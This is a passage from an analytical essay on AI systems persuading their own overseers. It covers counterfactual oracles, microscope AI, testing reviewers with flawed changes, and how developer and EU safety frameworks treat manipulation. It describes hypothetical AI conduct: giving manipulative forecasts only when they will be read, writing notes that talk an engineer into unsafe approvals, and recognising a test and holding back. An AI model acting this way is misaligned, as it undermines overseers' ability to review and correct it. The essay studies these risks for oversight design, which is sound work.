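where I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the true figure, o is the forecast and S is the score.

The score has to reward the oracle most for an honest forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of −(F − o)², which is minus the square of the forecast's error. If demand is equally likely to be 90 or 110 units, a forecast of 100 scores −100 either way. A forecast of 110 scores 0 half the time and −400 the other half, an average of −200. The oracle therefore does best by stating the average it expects. A message that would let the oracle control the engineer gets no reward, because she reads only the answers that can't be rewarded.

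This removes the incentive to persuade, but it works only for questions that a program can score later. Suppose the engineer asks how many outages the grid change would cause. For an unread forecast to get a proper score, the operators would have to install the change without seeing the forecast, which is what she is there to prevent. They might do that on an isolated test network, but not on the real one. The oracle also learns slowly. If one answer in 100 goes unread, 10,000 questions produce about 100 scores.

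The forecasts also predict only what will happen if nobody reads them. In a simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, whose investors and customers reacted to its predictions. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because publishing them changed the profits. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. Sometimes this does no harm. If the oracle predicts a blackout and the engineer prevents it, the forecast is very useful even though it turned out to be wrong.

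Both designs assume that the oracle cares only about the reward its developers gave it. They therefore work well against the problem of training that selects for misleading notes, but poorly against a system that already has goals of its own. Such a system could give accurate forecasts when nobody was going to read them and manipulative ones otherwise, if it could tell which case it was in. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random choice helps prevent this if it is made after the oracle has answered.

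Hubinger describes a more extreme restriction, microscope AI, in which nobody asks the system for answers. Developers train a model to make predictions, check that it isn't pursuing any objective, and then study its internal workings to learn what it has discovered. The engineer might learn from such a model which conditions make breakers fail and then write the grid change herself. She would have no note from the model that could persuade her. But the method requires powerful transparency tools and is too slow for routine decisions. Hubinger thinks it might suit a few important ones.

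### Waiting for oversight to catch up

Developers could also keep a system's persuasive skill low while letting its other abilities grow. In experiments by Hackenburg's team, training methods affected persuasiveness more than model size did, so developers seem to have some control over it. They can at least avoid rewarding systems for changing people's minds.

Going much further may be difficult, because persuasion seems to come with general ability. The models that persuaded people best mostly did so by producing many relevant factual claims quickly, and an engineer wants the same skill from a system that explains a grid change. A developer who trained that skill out would probably get a system that explains things badly. Teaching a system to refuse requests for propaganda is easier and helps against users who want to manipulate others, but it doesn't protect an overseer from a note the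 system itself writes to them.

AI systems may become skilled at persuasion before they develop other dangerous abilities. A system can learn persuasion from conversations that last minutes and produce a clear result, whereas a system that runs a company has to wait months to find out whether its plan worked. Developers might therefore have a system that can mislead its overseers before they have one that could do much harm by misleading them. That would be a good time to test how reliable their reviewers are.

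The developers could give a more capable system no responsibility for the grid until the engineers who review its changes have passed the test with known flaws. Suppose the developers want 95% confidence that the engineers catch at least 95% of flawed changes. The engineers would have to catch 59 out of 59, since engineers who catch 95% of flawed changes would do that only about 4.9% of the time. If they miss one, the developers would need a larger test in which the engineers catch 92 out of 93. If the engineers fail, the developers would have to improve the review or keep the less capable system.

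This policy doesn't depend on the unbounded form of the objection, and it tests the bounded form directly. It has two drawbacks. The developers have to build the system before they can test it, so the test exposes engineers to a possibly dangerous persuader, though the developers can limit that danger by giving those engineers no power to install anything. A system with bad goals might also recognise the test and hold back.

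Competition is the other obstacle to waiting. A developer who waits may lose customers to a less careful one, whose system may end up running the grid. A rule that applied to every developer would avoid this, but someone would have to check compliance, and it is harder to check that a safety test was done honestly than to check the size of a computer. The case for waiting is therefore strongest where a single body controls the use of the system, as a grid operator does, and weakest for a company deciding alone whether to train its next model.

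### Persuasion in safety policies

Some developers and regulators already treat persuasion as a dangerous capability, but mostly because of what people might do with it. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. In the current version, 3.1 (Google, April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

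Google labels the threshold exploratory and says that research on it is at an early stage. It recommends the same level of protection against model theft as for its thresholds on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It argues against stricter and more costly security, saying that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself.

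Those reasons are plausible for a propaganda campaign, which newspapers and rival campaigns have months to answer, but much less so for an overseer. An engineer can approve an unsafe change within minutes of reading a note, possibly without anyone outside the building knowing that the note exists.

The framework classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who use or steal the model. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google requires acceptable deployment safeguards before releasing it to outsiders, but not before using it internally or developing it further. So a model could reach the manipulation threshold and keep writing notes to Google's own engineers without triggering that requirement.

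The framework also sets a lower threshold that is more relevant to the persuasion objection. A model reaches it when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Stealth here means the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms. Talking a reviewer into approval would presumably count, although the definition doesn't mention persuasion. Once a model reaches this threshold, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from important internal uses, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

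*Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, assesses harmful manipulation as a form of misuse and covers loss of control in a separate chapter. The report's account of its misuse safeguard tests has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

Google tests manipulation on people and, according to Google DeepMind (2026), measures both how well a model manipulates and how readily it tries. Both measurements are necessary because manipulative tactics didn't change more minds in Akbulut's study of conversations about public policy, so counting the tactics alone would have overstated the danger.

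Under its original 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. The most serious level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to the strong form of the objection. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would address the risk in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

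That may be a reasonable way to protect voters, but rules about how customers use a product don't cover what an AI system writes to its overseers, such as an engineer who reviews its work.

The European Union took a position closer to Google's. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories developing the most capable models should assess. Loss of control is a separate item, as are cyberattacks and weapons.

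A threshold for overseers would need a different measurement from one for the public. Developers could give reviewers the same flawed changes with and without the model's notes. If reviewers approved 5% of them without the notes and 20% with them, the notes would be causing 15 extra unsafe approvals for every 100 flawed changes. This test would not show whether a model can change people's political views, because a model could fail it without having that ability, or have the ability and still pass.
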